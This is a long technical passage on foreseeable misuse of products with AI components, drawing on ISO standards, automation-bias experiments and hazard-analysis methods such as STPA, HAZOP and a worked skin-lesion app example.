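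The two senses of "abuse" differ more, because one blames the user and the other blames whoever designed or introduced the automation. In medical practice, a technician who disables a ventilator's alarms has committed abnormal use. If the alarms kept going off for no reason, Parasuraman and Riley would call this disuse, which they trace largely to false alarms. A product can therefore also be dangerous because people trust it too little.

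### Updates after habits have formed

Suppose a hospital's fracture-detection software often misses broken wrists. The radiologists learn this and examine every wrist closely, but only glance at ribs, where the software has always done well. An update then improves its performance on wrists and makes it slightly worse on ribs. Average accuracy rises, and the vendor truthfully reports an improvement in the release notes. The radiologists still only glance at ribs, which used to do little harm but now lets errors through.

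When a new version of a product makes different errors but users behave as before, a maker who watches only for new kinds of misuse would find nothing. The maker has to compare the new pattern of errors with the habits users formed with the old version.

This is harder if the product keeps changing. The last draft of ISO/TS 24971-2, guidance on machine learning in medical devices, distinguishes planned retraining from continuous learning, in which the device may change with each new patient's data (ISO, 2026). According to ISO/IEC, continuous improvement undermines verification because the function moves further and further from the behaviour engineers tested. Tests with users have the same problem, since a study of how doctors respond to the software's errors covers only the errors it made at the time.

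Greenlight Guru describes one safeguard, which is to return to an earlier version if performance falls outside accepted limits. This does not undo the habits users formed with the newer version. Radiologists who had got used to its better performance on wrists might no longer be checking wrist images.

### Inputs without a fixed list

A machine with five dials, each with four positions, has 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and an engineer could test them all. A text box that accepts 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, sequences. Most of these are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

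Designers therefore have to group inputs by the user's purpose and circumstances. One group might be people who ask about the dose of a medicine, with a subgroup who don't mention that the patient is pregnant or a child. These groupings can miss whole kinds of use, because people may use the same product for help with a menu and to find out if a chest pain is serious.

Intended use is also harder to define for such a product. If the supplier invites people to ask about anything, hardly any question conflicts with the information supplied. If the supplier gives no information, Guide 51 defines intended use by generally understood patterns of use, which may not exist yet for a new kind of product. In both cases it's better to analyse the dangerous uses than to spend a long time deciding whether they count as misuse.

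### Monitors that are themselves learned

The camera that monitors the driver for inattention is often a learned component too, so it can also have unknown limits. Training it to recognise a sleeping driver requires examples of sleeping drivers, and engineers cannot reasonably let people fall asleep at the wheel on public roads to collect them. They can film volunteers pretending to sleep, but the camera may then learn to recognise pretended sleep instead of real sleep.

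A monitor can also share the weaknesses of the component it protects. Suppose a company adds a second model to its fracture software to reject unsuitable images. If both models learned from the same hospital's images, both may fail on images from an unfamiliar type of scanner, so the second model may accept the images that the main model gets wrong. As with the sunglasses and the low sun, multiplying the two average failure rates would underestimate the risk of both failing together.

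A simple rule can sometimes work better, such as having the software reject any file that gives the patient's age as under 18. This check depends on someone having entered the right age, but not on which patients were in the training data. ISO/IEC TR 5469 includes this general approach, as it covers the use of non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers AI used as a safety mechanism as well as AI that performs the main function. A learned driver monitor with safety requirements of its own would therefore come under the same guidance as learned perception of the road.

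### From products that act to products that advise

The definitions of direct and indirect misuse in ISO 21448 do not mention medical software or chatbots, but one can extend the distinction to products that give advice. A wrong output then corresponds to hazardous behaviour, and a person's check of that output corresponds to control.

| In ISO 21448 | In a car | In fracture software, by extension |
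|---|---|---|
| Hazardous behaviour | The car steers out of its lane | The software reports no fracture when there is one |
| Direct misuse | The driver activates a highway function in a city | A clinician submits a child's X-ray to software made for adults |
| Control | The driver corrects the steering | The radiologist examines the image independently |
| Indirect misuse | The driver falls asleep | The radiologist signs the report without looking at the image |

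The extension is useful because it separates two engineering problems. The maker can deal with the child's X-ray by checking the patient's age or training the software on children's X-rays, but neither measure would help with the radiologist who does not look.

The automotive model of indirect misuse fits AI advice imperfectly, however. A car that steers out of its lane will keep going unless someone intervenes, but wrong advice usually does nothing until someone acts on it. The person who accepts the advice therefore helps cause the harm, as well as failing to prevent it. Calling this "indirect" misuse is correct with respect to the output but understates the person's part in the harm. Errors of omission fit the model better, since a patient whose condition the system misses goes untreated unless somebody notices.

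A person's check of an output may also depend on that output. A driver can see the edge of the road whatever the car is doing, but a radiologist who has already read "no fracture" may look at the image differently. A wrong output can therefore weaken the check that is supposed to catch it.

In a conversation, the same misuse can be both direct and indirect. Someone who believes a chatbot's wrong answer may base the next question on it, and the false premise can then lead to another wrong answer. The overtrust is indirect misuse with respect to the first answer and direct misuse with respect to the second. Classifying each pair of misuse and hazardous behaviour separately, as seems best for cars, handles this reasonably well.

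A correct answer that someone misapplies is harder to classify. If a parent asks for the adult dose of a medicine, gets the right figure and gives that dose to a child, there is no wrong output for the misuse to cause or leave uncorrected. An analyst could call the output hazardous because it did not include a question about who would take the medicine, but that would be a very broad definition of "wrong". Finally, many people who ask for advice cannot check it, which is often why they asked. For them, the nearest equivalent of controllability may be close to zero even when they use the product as intended.

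### Experiments with wrong advice

Several experiments have measured how often people follow wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had actually prepared the suggestions, each of which gave a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

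| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of these cases right. The effect is large, though it comes from comparing right advice with wrong advice, not advice with no advice. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the lack of correct advice rather than harm from the wrong advice.

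Other work suggests that at least part of the effect is harmful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) mentions older research in which incorrect prompts from computer-aided detection made readers miss cancers they had found unaided.

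*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows why a baseline matters. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A commercial assistant built on large language models ran during every consultation, but the doctors could see its live suggestions only in some of them, chosen at random.

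When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it in 55.8% of consultations where its suggestions were visible and 38.8% of those where they were hidden. Doctors and software can make the same mistake independently, and on these figures about 70% of the apparent deference would have happened anyway. The remaining difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (P = 0.09), so the study suggests overreliance but does not establish it.

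The assistant also helped doctors in the same study. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions, compared with 62.3% without. The cases were deliberately difficult, the doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, and one of the paper's affiliations is the company that makes the assistant. Even so, the study illustrates how a product can raise accuracy overall and still mislead people when it is wrong.

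*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower rate of automation bias among pathology experts, who judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, first on their own and then after seeing the AI's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one, so automation bias occurred in about 7% of the assessments.

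That rate is hard to compare with the mammography results, because the AI gave no wrong advice in many of the 560 assessments. If it had contradicted a correct first estimate in 140 of them, the experts would have abandoned their estimate in 27% of those cases. Committing to an estimate first may also have protected them from following wrong advice. Time pressure did not change the rate of about 7%, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

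The task and the participants also affect whether a study finds automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies in which experts did realistic tasks found much weaker evidence, and the four that found no automation bias also had experts do realistic tasks. Some of the published effect may therefore reflect people hurrying through a task that did not matter to them.

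The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an annotation experiment in which 2,784 participants with no special expertise were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when this took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Part of what researchers call automation bias may just be a tendency to follow advice, whether or not it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate under either label. This makes little difference to a designer, since the wrong advice still comes from the product.

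*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 1,592 members of the public, and found that both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct AI advice than to follow wrong advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The cadets' training and experience did not appear to reduce their rejection of correct advice in the same way. The experiment measured only errors of commission, so it does not show what either group would have missed if the AI had given no advice.

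Withholding an AI product's output can itself lead to errors. In selective prediction, the software gives no output when it is uncertain, so that doctors see fewer wrong suggestions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared this with ordinary AI advice and found that it helped overall but increased false negatives. Clinicians missed more conditions that were present, possibly because they took the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong. A designer who adds this safeguard therefore has to consider that people may assume all is well when the software gives no output.

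### Guidance for medical devices

ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026), published in June 2026, explains how to apply the medical device risk standard, ISO 14971, to devices that use machine learning, without changing the standard's requirements. Its table of examples links hazards, including overtrust, to sequences of events, harms and possible controls, according to *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) by NSF, a certification and consulting organisation. NSF considers this table the most practically valuable part of the document.

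ISO also recommended in the last draft that the team managing the risks include people trained in usability engineering, who understand how transparency and explainability affect the use of a device. IEC 62366-3, a usability document for these devices, is under development, according to the Johner Institute's *Regulatory requirements for medical devices with machine learning*.

An annex introduces six levels of autonomy, from Level 0, manual support, to Level 5, full autonomy with continuous learning. The level matters for misuse because it affects how much safety depends on human checks. When software only supports a decision, a radiologist who stops looking at the images removes an important safeguard. The maker of a fully autonomous device can't count on that safeguard at all. Combining autonomy and continuous learning in the top level seems unhelpful, though, since a device could act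 alone without ever changing, or keep learning while a doctor makes every decision.

The document does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. The scope of the February 2026 draft included this exclusion, but the abstract of the draft that ISO (2025) put to a vote in August 2025 did not. NSF calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky" because these models are machine-learning models under the document's own definition. The boundary is especially unclear for hybrids, such as a language model that can only choose between a few fixed categories. Manufacturers will have to decide whether the exclusion covers their device and justify that decision.

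NSF's objection is sound as a matter of definition, but ISO may have had a practical reason. According to NSF, the guidance assumes limited variety in the inputs, a bounded set of outputs and a right answer to test against. A chatbot that gives medical advice has none of these in the usual sense. Its maker must still analyze foreseeable misuse under ISO 14971 if the product is a medical device, but the exclusion leaves the maker without this guidance where the range of possible misuse is widest.

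NSF also finds that the document lists many risks but doesn't explain how to measure them. For overtrust, a manufacturer would want to know what share of the software's errors doctors need to catch, and how to test whether they do.

### Guidance for cars and safety functions

ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI elements, but leaves hazard analysis to those standards and others. Engineers would therefore identify the problem of a sleeping driver by analysing the whole car, then use ISO/PAS 8800 to work out what a camera system based on machine learning must be able to detect. One clause covers safe operation guidance and preventing misuse in the field, and another covers retraining, revalidating and reapproving AI before redeployment. Unlike ISO 21448, the document also covers AI that does not need to understand the car's surroundings, such as software that optimises an engine.

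TR 5469 is not specific to any industry. ISO/IEC describe three steps for reducing risk, in order of priority: safer design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. TR 5469 concentrates on the second step and offers no method for using AI in the other two. A machine maker who replaces the printed manual with a chatbot would be using AI in the third step, and would have to look elsewhere for guidance on what happens when the chatbot gives a wrong instruction.

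### Machines that change themselves

The December 2024 draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, was not approved, and neither was the next draft, according to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells risk-assessment software. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a third draft on 20 July 2026.

AI does not seem to have been the main obstacle. After the second rejection, the French labour ministry listed guards for moving transmission parts and the meaning of tolerable risk as the two main matters that needed clarification.

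The foreword to the third draft, reproduced in Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), lists a new reference to "self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence". The reference is in the clause on identifying hazards, where designers consider the states a machine can be in. IBF Solutions describes the behaviour as unintended and warns that anyone hoping for specific guidance on AI will be disappointed.

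For details, IBF Solutions refers designers to the report ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021), which covers machine learning designed to act within specific limits. The report should help with a sorting robot that is supposed to stay within a fixed range of movements but drifts outside it, though it would be less useful for a robot designed to find new movements for itself.

Operators' expectations also make misuse harder to predict. Someone who has worked beside the sorting robot for a year knows where its arm goes and may reach past it to free a jammed part. If the robot has since learned a quicker route, the same reach could put a hand in the arm's way. The definition of foreseeable misuse covers this reach, but to predict it, the designer has to consider what the operator has learned to expect from the robot.

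## Finding misuse scenarios during design

To plan for a misuse such as the operator's reach past the sorting robot, a design team needs a misuse scenario that describes who does what with the product, why, in what surroundings, and what goes wrong. Engineers can reproduce a scenario such as "a driver reads a message at dusk while the car approaches faded lane markings", whereas "the driver is inattentive" is too vague to test.

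Several techniques help a team derive misuse scenarios from a product description. They start from different places, such as a person's mistake, a command or a step in a task, so each finds some scenarios that the others miss.

### What the team needs before it starts

The October 2025 draft of ISO 12100, the machinery standard, asks designers to collect the history of accidents, incidents and malfunctions for the machine or similar ones. They should also learn from people who use similar machines and, where practicable, talk to potential users. For a new kind of machine, designers can often compare a hazardous situation with one on a different type of machine, if they know enough about how the accidents happened.

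Experience with similar products can reveal misuse that has not yet hurt anyone. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report on driver interfaces by the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a study in which the researcher Mica Endsley recorded six months of driving a Tesla Model S. The lever for cruise control and automatic steering was directly below the turn signal lever, and several times the car sped up when she had meant to change lanes. A team that plans to put two similar levers next to each other can add this mistake to its list of misuse scenarios.

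The team also needs a list of people that extends beyond the buyer. ISO's draft includes apprentices, visitors, maintenance staff, and office staff who know the site's safety rules but little about the machine. For each group, the team considers normal operation and tasks such as setting up, cleaning, clearing a jam and restarting after an unplanned stop. Shortcuts are especially tempting while a machine is stopped, because it is producing nothing.

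The misuse scenarios that an analysis finds also depend on who takes part. ISO's guidance on medical device risk gives examples of suitable personnel, including clinical experts, service engineers and staff who handle complaints. Service engineers and complaints staff are particularly useful for finding misuse because they hear what customers do with the product. The examples include neither a lay user nor a usability specialist, which is a surprising gap for devices that people use at home.

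The team can find misuse scenarios for a learned component by listing the conditions that are rare in its training data, then asking which predictable behaviour would expose the component to each.

### Behaviours to expect

ISO's draft gives examples of operator behaviour that designers should consider. Most of them apply well beyond machinery:

- **Loss of control**, especially of hand-held or mobile machines. Someone's hand shakes while photographing a skin mark for an app.
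- **Reflexes** when something goes wrong. A driver jerks the wheel when the car brakes unexpectedly.
- **Lapses of concentration, stress or carelessness.** A nurse enters one patient's data under another's name.
- **The "path of least resistance".** A clinician uploads the image that is already open instead of looking for the right one.
- **Pressure to keep the machine running.** An operator restarts a sorting robot without finding out why it stopped.
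- **The behaviour of certain people**, such as children. A child presses the buttons on a parked car's screen.
- **Accidental disabling of a safety function** by someone untrained or inexperienced. A new employee closes a warning and unknowingly switches off all later ones.

The list is a set of prompts, and a single act can fit several of them. It also barely covers trust that builds over months of good performance, which is a serious omission for products with learned components.

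According to the draft, people also have an incentive to get round a safeguard if it slows their work, is hard to use, prevents a task, or seems unsuitable for its purpose. A team should therefore repeat its search for misuse scenarios after adding each safeguard. For example, if an app rejects half of all photographs as too dark, some users will brighten them with editing software, and the app will receive images unlike those it was trained on.

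### The Annex B method

Annex B of ISO 21448 includes a method for deriving misuse scenarios, which first appeared as Annex E of the standard's 2019 predecessor. The annex is informative, so a car maker may use another method.

*Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (Patel and Jung, 2025) describes a process for finding misuse scenarios during design. The team starts with the system's purpose, users and environment, then lists unintended uses that could lead to a hazard. It sorts these by severity and likelihood, writes scenarios for them, and evaluates each scenario along with any countermeasures.

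The method brings together several elements in a table. Patel and Jung complete one row for a car that is changing lanes by itself:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The driver |
| Mental cause | False recognition or misjudgement |
| Interaction with the system | The driver takes over late, or takes over and steers too much or too little |
| Surroundings | A highway in clear daylight, with light traffic and missing lane markings |
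| Hazardous scenario | The camera cannot locate the lane boundary and the car asks the driver to take over. The driver fails to do so, and the car leaves its lane |

False recognition means that the driver perceives the situation wrongly, while misjudgement means choosing the wrong action for it. For example, a driver who doesn't notice the request to take over has made a recognition error, but one who notices it and assumes the car will manage has made a misjudgement. A louder alert may help the first driver but probably not the second.

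A team can use the table to record scenarios without finding new ones. In Patel and Jung's version, the first column already includes the missing markings and the request to take over, so somebody must have thought of the event beforehand. Patel and colleagues mention brainstorming and existing knowledge as sources of scenarios. A team can also find new ones by changing one entry in the table at a time. If there is a truck alongside, leaving the lane leads to a collision. If the person who acts is a passenger, they might see the car drifting and grab the wheel.

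Combining these categories soon produces too many rows. Four kinds of people, five mental causes, six interactions and ten sets of surroundings give 1,200 combinations, most of them uninteresting or impossible. The team has to choose among them, and may discard an unfamiliar combination that turns out to matter.

Patel and Jung use only two mental causes. A driver who perceives and decides correctly but presses the wrong button fits neither, so a team also needs an entry for slips. Adding a column to their table that marks the misuse as direct or indirect would also be useful. In the row above, the late takeover is indirect misuse, since the camera would have lost the lane boundary even if the driver had been attentive.

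### Following commands and feedback with STPA

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. It is suitable for analysing misuse because it looks for dangerous interactions even when every part works. *Missing no Interaction*, a paper that applies STPA to Continental's automated driving system Cruising Chauffeur, contrasts it with event tree analysis. According to the paper, event tree analysis can be used to analyse the probability that certain situations lead to hazards, but not to explore systematically which situations might do so.

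Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, in *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, set out the four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as injuries, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. It includes commands in one direction and feedback in the other.
3. For each command, look for contexts in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out why an unsafe command might occur. The answers are "loss scenarios".

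To find misuse, the team includes the driver in the diagram as a controller. The driver's commands might be "switch on the assistant" and "take over the steering". Either can be unsafe if the driver gives it in the wrong context or at the wrong time, or fails to give it. Switching on a highway assistant in a city is a command in the wrong context, so it is direct misuse. Not taking over when the assistant makes an error is a missing command, which is usually indirect misuse.

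The fourth step is to ask what the driver believed. Van der Ploeg and colleagues give three causes of mode confusion that work well as prompts. A driver may misperceive what the system is doing, for example thinking that cruise control has slowed the car for traffic when a hill has slowed it. A driver may not know how the system works, and assume that emergency braking detects animals. Or a driver may misunderstand what the system's limits mean for safety, and look away even though the car can't handle a complicated merge.

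They also trace a case similar to the earlier example of mode confusion. A driver presses the wrong button, gets no visible feedback about the current mode, and lets go of the wheel. Pressing the wrong button is a triggering condition, and the missing feedback is a functional insufficiency.

STPA needs some adaptation to produce the results ISO 21448 requires. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2024), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, add a fifth step in which engineers explicitly describe the triggering conditions. They note that the worked example in ISO 21448 specifies only causal factors. Ahlbrecht and colleagues instead change the fourth step, so that every loss scenario must include at least one triggering condition and at least one functional insufficiency. This rule is useful for analysing misuse because it prevents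 a team from recording only "driver error".

The technique depends heavily on the diagram. If the team leaves out passengers, it will probably miss the scenario in which a passenger grabs the wheel. Some misuse, such as unbuckling a seat belt, is also hard to express as a command to the car. Ahlbrecht and colleagues say their approach supports the search for direct misuse and can help find weaknesses that prevent a system from detecting indirect misuse. But they model neither kind in their own example, an automated shuttle at a bus stop, and they recommend modelling the interaction between people and the vehicle in more detail.

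### Applying guide words to what people do

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, dates from the 1970s and is common in the process industries. A team combines a quantity such as temperature or flow with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". "No flow" might lead the team to discuss a blocked pipe. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) points out that HAZOP considers deviations from what should happen, not component failure modes. It can therefore cover a person's actions too.

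Suppose the action is "take over the steering when the car asks". The guide words might prompt these deviations:

- **No:** The driver doesn't respond.
- **Less:** The driver touches the wheel but doesn't steer.
- **More:** The driver steers so hard that the car swerves.
- **Reverse:** The driver tries to switch the assistant back on.
- **Late:** The driver responds after the car has left its lane.

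The team then discusses why each deviation might occur and what would follow. To do this, the team first needs a good description of the normal interaction. Van der Ploeg and colleagues mention earlier work by Warg and others that used sequence diagrams to describe it. These diagrams show each action and response between driver and car in order, so engineers can examine them one by one.

Guide words are easy to learn and can produce results early in development. Their main weakness is the number of deviations they can generate. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* warns of a combinatorial explosion when analysts consider too many deviations or go into too much detail. It also finds no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field, so the choice of words depends on the expertise of those who start the study. Because the team examines one deviation at a time,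 it can miss harm that occurs only when two happen together, such as when a driver responds late and the monitoring camera also fails to detect the driver.

### Use-related risk analysis for medical devices

Makers of medical devices often organise the search by task. In a use-related risk analysis, they describe the users and the places of use, then break use of the device into small steps. For each step, they record what a user might do wrong, what harm could follow, how severe it would be, and which control should prevent it. They call tasks in which an error could cause serious harm "critical tasks", and later test whether representative users can do them safely.

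Designers start with the intended workflow, observations of users, and complaints about similar devices. From these they build a table that links each error to a control and a test. For a home blood glucose meter, one row might describe a user with sticky fingers who gets a falsely high reading and takes too much insulin. The control might be an on-screen instruction to wash both hands, and the test would show whether users follow it.

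This method is weak because the team starts from tasks the maker has in mind. If "photograph your pet" isn't one of the steps, nobody will ask what happens when someone does it. The team can also leave out deliberate shortcuts if it classifies them as abnormal use. A list of separate steps also does little to show that someone who checks the first ten results carefully may not check the hundredth.

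### A worked example: an app for skin lesions

A hypothetical phone app uses a learned component to sort photographs of moles and other skin marks into "low risk" and "see a doctor". According to its instructions, the app is for adults, who should photograph one mark at a time in daylight from about 10 cm. It is unsuitable for marks under nails, and anyone whose doctor has asked for an examination must attend it whatever the app's result.

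The worst foreseeable outcome is that someone with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, gets treatment too late. A team using the techniques above might produce this list.

| Misuse | Likely reason | Prompt that finds it | Consequence | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user takes the photograph at night under a yellow lamp | It is the easiest thing to do | ISO 12100 behaviours | The app may call a melanoma low risk | Direct |
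| A parent photographs a child's mole | The parent assumes age makes no difference | Annex B, with a different person | The app judges a kind of image missing from its training data | Direct |
| A user photographs a dark streak under a toenail | The user has forgotten the restriction | Use-related risk analysis, at the step "choose a mark" | As above | Direct |
| A worried user repeats the photograph until the result is "low risk" | The user wants reassurance | Guide word "more" | The app has more chances to be wrong | Direct |
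| A user skips a required examination after a "low risk" result | The user trusts the app too much | STPA, with "attend the examination" as a missing command | Nobody catches a wrong result | Indirect |
| A receptionist postpones an appointment after hearing the result | The clinic is busy | List of people around the user | A doctor catches a wrong result later, or not at all | Indirect |
| A user relies on last year's result although the mole has grown | The user remembers the answer but not its date | Guide word "late" | The user doesn't seek help | Unclear |

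Repeating the photograph can make a false "low risk" result more likely, even if each picture follows the instructions. Suppose the app recognises a particular melanoma in 90% of photographs, so that one photograph has a 10% chance of a false "low risk". If the user takes up to three and stops at the first "low risk", the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, assuming that the errors are independent. Photographs of the same mole are similar, so the true figure is probably between 10% and 27%.

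The last row is unclear because the app may have been right a year ago. Skipping the examination can also cause harm after a correct result, because the doctor might have looked at the whole back and found a melanoma elsewhere. The team should keep both scenarios on the list even though the app's output may have been correct in each, as with the correct adult dose given to a child.

A failure on dark skin caused by too few examples of it in the training data is a functional insufficiency, like the wolf alarm's failure on bare grass. It occurs during intended use, so it does not belong in the table.

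### Ranking the scenarios

A team can't give every scenario equal attention. ISO's machinery draft bases risk estimates on the same elements as Guide 51. Designers must consider the most severe harm that can realistically occur, even if it is not very probable. ISO also accepts that a lack of data or resources often makes a numerical estimate impossible.

The probability of misuse is especially hard to estimate before anyone has bought the product, so the US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors gives more weight to severity. This emphasis works well for a device whose possible errors range from a wasted test strip to a fatal dose. It does not help much with the skin app, because nearly every scenario in the table could lead to a late cancer diagnosis.

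Alternatively, the team can estimate how much harm it would prevent by eliminating each misuse. Suppose 200 people with melanoma use the app, and 15% of them take badly lit photographs. The app misses 10% of melanomas in good photographs and 30% in badly lit ones, so it gives a false "low risk" to 17 of the 170 people with good photographs and 9 of the 30 with badly lit ones, or 26 in all. If half of these people skip a required examination as a result, 13 get a late diagnosis.

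If better lighting made every photograph good, the app would still miss 20 melanomas, and 10 people would be diagnosed late instead of 13. If everyone attended the examination and the doctors missed nothing, all 13 would be diagnosed in time. The skipped examination should therefore rank above poor lighting.

The ranking does not depend on the guess that half of the 26 skipped the examination. If only a fifth did, eliminating that misuse would prevent about 5 late diagnoses, and better lighting would prevent about 1. The ratio stays the same because bad lighting causes harm in this example only when somebody also skips the examination. A design team could still work on lighting first, since detecting a dark photograph is much easier than getting a reluctant patient to a clinic.

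Teams should be careful about dropping scenarios that only just meet a numerical target. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Validating Foreseeable Misuse in Safety of the Intended Functionality*, studied drivers who rely on automatic emergency braking at high speeds, where the design suppresses it. They began with STPA and a numerical risk estimate, which suggested that the scenario narrowly met the acceptance criteria. After simulation and tests with drivers, they concluded that significant risks can remain even when the system works as designed.

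### When to stop

No technique can prove that a list of misuse scenarios is complete. Ahlbrecht and colleagues state that nobody can guarantee that hazard identification is complete for an automated vehicle in an open environment. ISO 21448 allows for this by treating unknown hazardous scenarios separately. Van der Ploeg and colleagues explain that the aim is to use verification and validation to reduce the probability of harm from these scenarios to an acceptable level.

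A reasonable minimum is to consider every combination of user group and task, and to continue until new sessions produce only variations on existing scenarios. If the same engineers attend every session, however, a lack of new scenarios may only mean that they have run out of ideas.

Two teams working separately can give a better estimate of how many scenarios have been missed. Suppose team A finds 40 scenarios, team B finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. Team B has found 24 of team A's 40, or 60%. If it has also found 60% of all scenarios, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so about four are missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

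This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all scenarios are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious ones and may overlook the same unusual ones. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so four missing scenarios is better read as a minimum. The method is still useful for showing that many scenarios are missing. If the lists shared only 10 scenarios, the estimated total would be 120, and the teams would have found half of them.

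Even a good list of misuse scenarios goes out of date. ISO's draft requires designers to update the information on which the risk assessment is based as the design develops or when the machine needs modification. Retraining a learned component is also a good reason to repeat the search for misuse scenarios.

### Using language models to propose scenarios

Language models are well suited to the repetitive part of this work. For example, combining 12 user actions with 8 guide words and 6 user groups gives 576 entries, and a team that spent three minutes on each would need almost 29 hours of meetings. A model can draft all the entries quickly and can also sort thousands of customer complaints by the kind of misuse they describe.

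A model is less useful for ranking scenarios. It can describe in convincing detail a receptionist who postpones an appointment, but that is not evidence that receptionists often do this. The team needs complaints, observation or tests to find out how often it happens. A model is also not a fully independent second team for the estimate above, because its training data probably includes many of the accident reports and standards that the engineers learned from.

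A manufacturer can use one of its older products to check whether a model helps find misuses. It gives the model only the design documents from before the product went on sale, then counts how many of the misuses that customers later reported appear among the model's proposals. It should also count the useless proposals, because somebody has to read them. The test is fair only if the reported misuses were not in the model's training data, so unpublished complaints work best.

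Using a model this way is probably worthwhile even if most of its proposals are poor, because engineers can reject a bad scenario in a minute, while missing a realistic one can lead to an injury. But the engineers should write their own list first. If they start from a fluent list of 576 entries, they may assume it covers everything and stop looking.

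## Measuring misuse in simulators and on the road

The harm a misuse scenario will cause depends on how often people misuse the product that way, how often the misuse triggers or coincides with hazardous behaviour, and how often people still recover, so engineers can't estimate it from a list of scenarios alone.

All of these need a denominator. Fifty ignored warnings would be alarming over 100 km of driving but trivial over a million km. The choice of unit matters too, because a share of driving time doesn't show how misuse is spread across drivers. Drivers read for 10% of the time if one in ten reads throughout every trip and the rest never do, or if everyone reads for six minutes an hour. A lockout aimed at persistent offenders would help only in the first case.

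Researchers mostly use simulators to study recovery, because they can stage a dangerous event on demand. To find out how often people misuse a product, researchers have to observe them using it in ordinary life.

### A simulator study of late take-overs

Patel and Jung used a static simulator with a Logitech steering wheel and pedals to test their scenario of an automated lane change on a road with missing markings. The hazard is that the car leaves its lane. The car warns the driver 6.04 seconds into the simulation and asks the driver to take over at 7.96 seconds. The driver takes over by pressing a button on the wheel. Taking longer than 1.77 seconds to do so counts as misuse, as does steering more or less than the angle that would centre the car in its lane.

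Drivers kept control in 22 of the 50 test cases, and the car left its lane in the other 28, or 56%. Patel and Jung do not state how many people drove. If each case had a different driver, the 95% confidence interval for the lane-departure rate would be about 42% to 70%, but if one person drove all 50, the result would describe only that person.

Repetition would also affect take-over times. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found that people took over about a second faster the second time. In Patel and Jung's study, the take-over request always came at the same moment, so a returning driver could have learned to expect it.

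The five cases printed as examples do not suggest that taking over quickly was decisive in keeping the car in its lane. The only timely driver took over after 1.16 seconds and still left the lane, while two of the four late drivers stayed in it. In one of the other two late cases, the car left the lane 0.25 seconds before the driver took over, although the table lists the interval as 0.46 seconds.

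### The metric and the probabilities

To judge how well a system detects and mitigates misuse, Patel and Jung define the Foreseeable Misuse Evaluation Metric:

FMEM = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

In a true positive (TP), there is a hazard and a late take-over, and the system identifies and mitigates the misuse. In a false negative (FN), there is also a hazard and a late take-over, but the system fails to detect the misuse. In a false positive (FP), the system reports misuse although there was no hazard or the take-over was timely. In a true negative (TN), the system correctly reports no misuse. The paper's wording also includes late take-overs among the true negatives, presumably by mistake.

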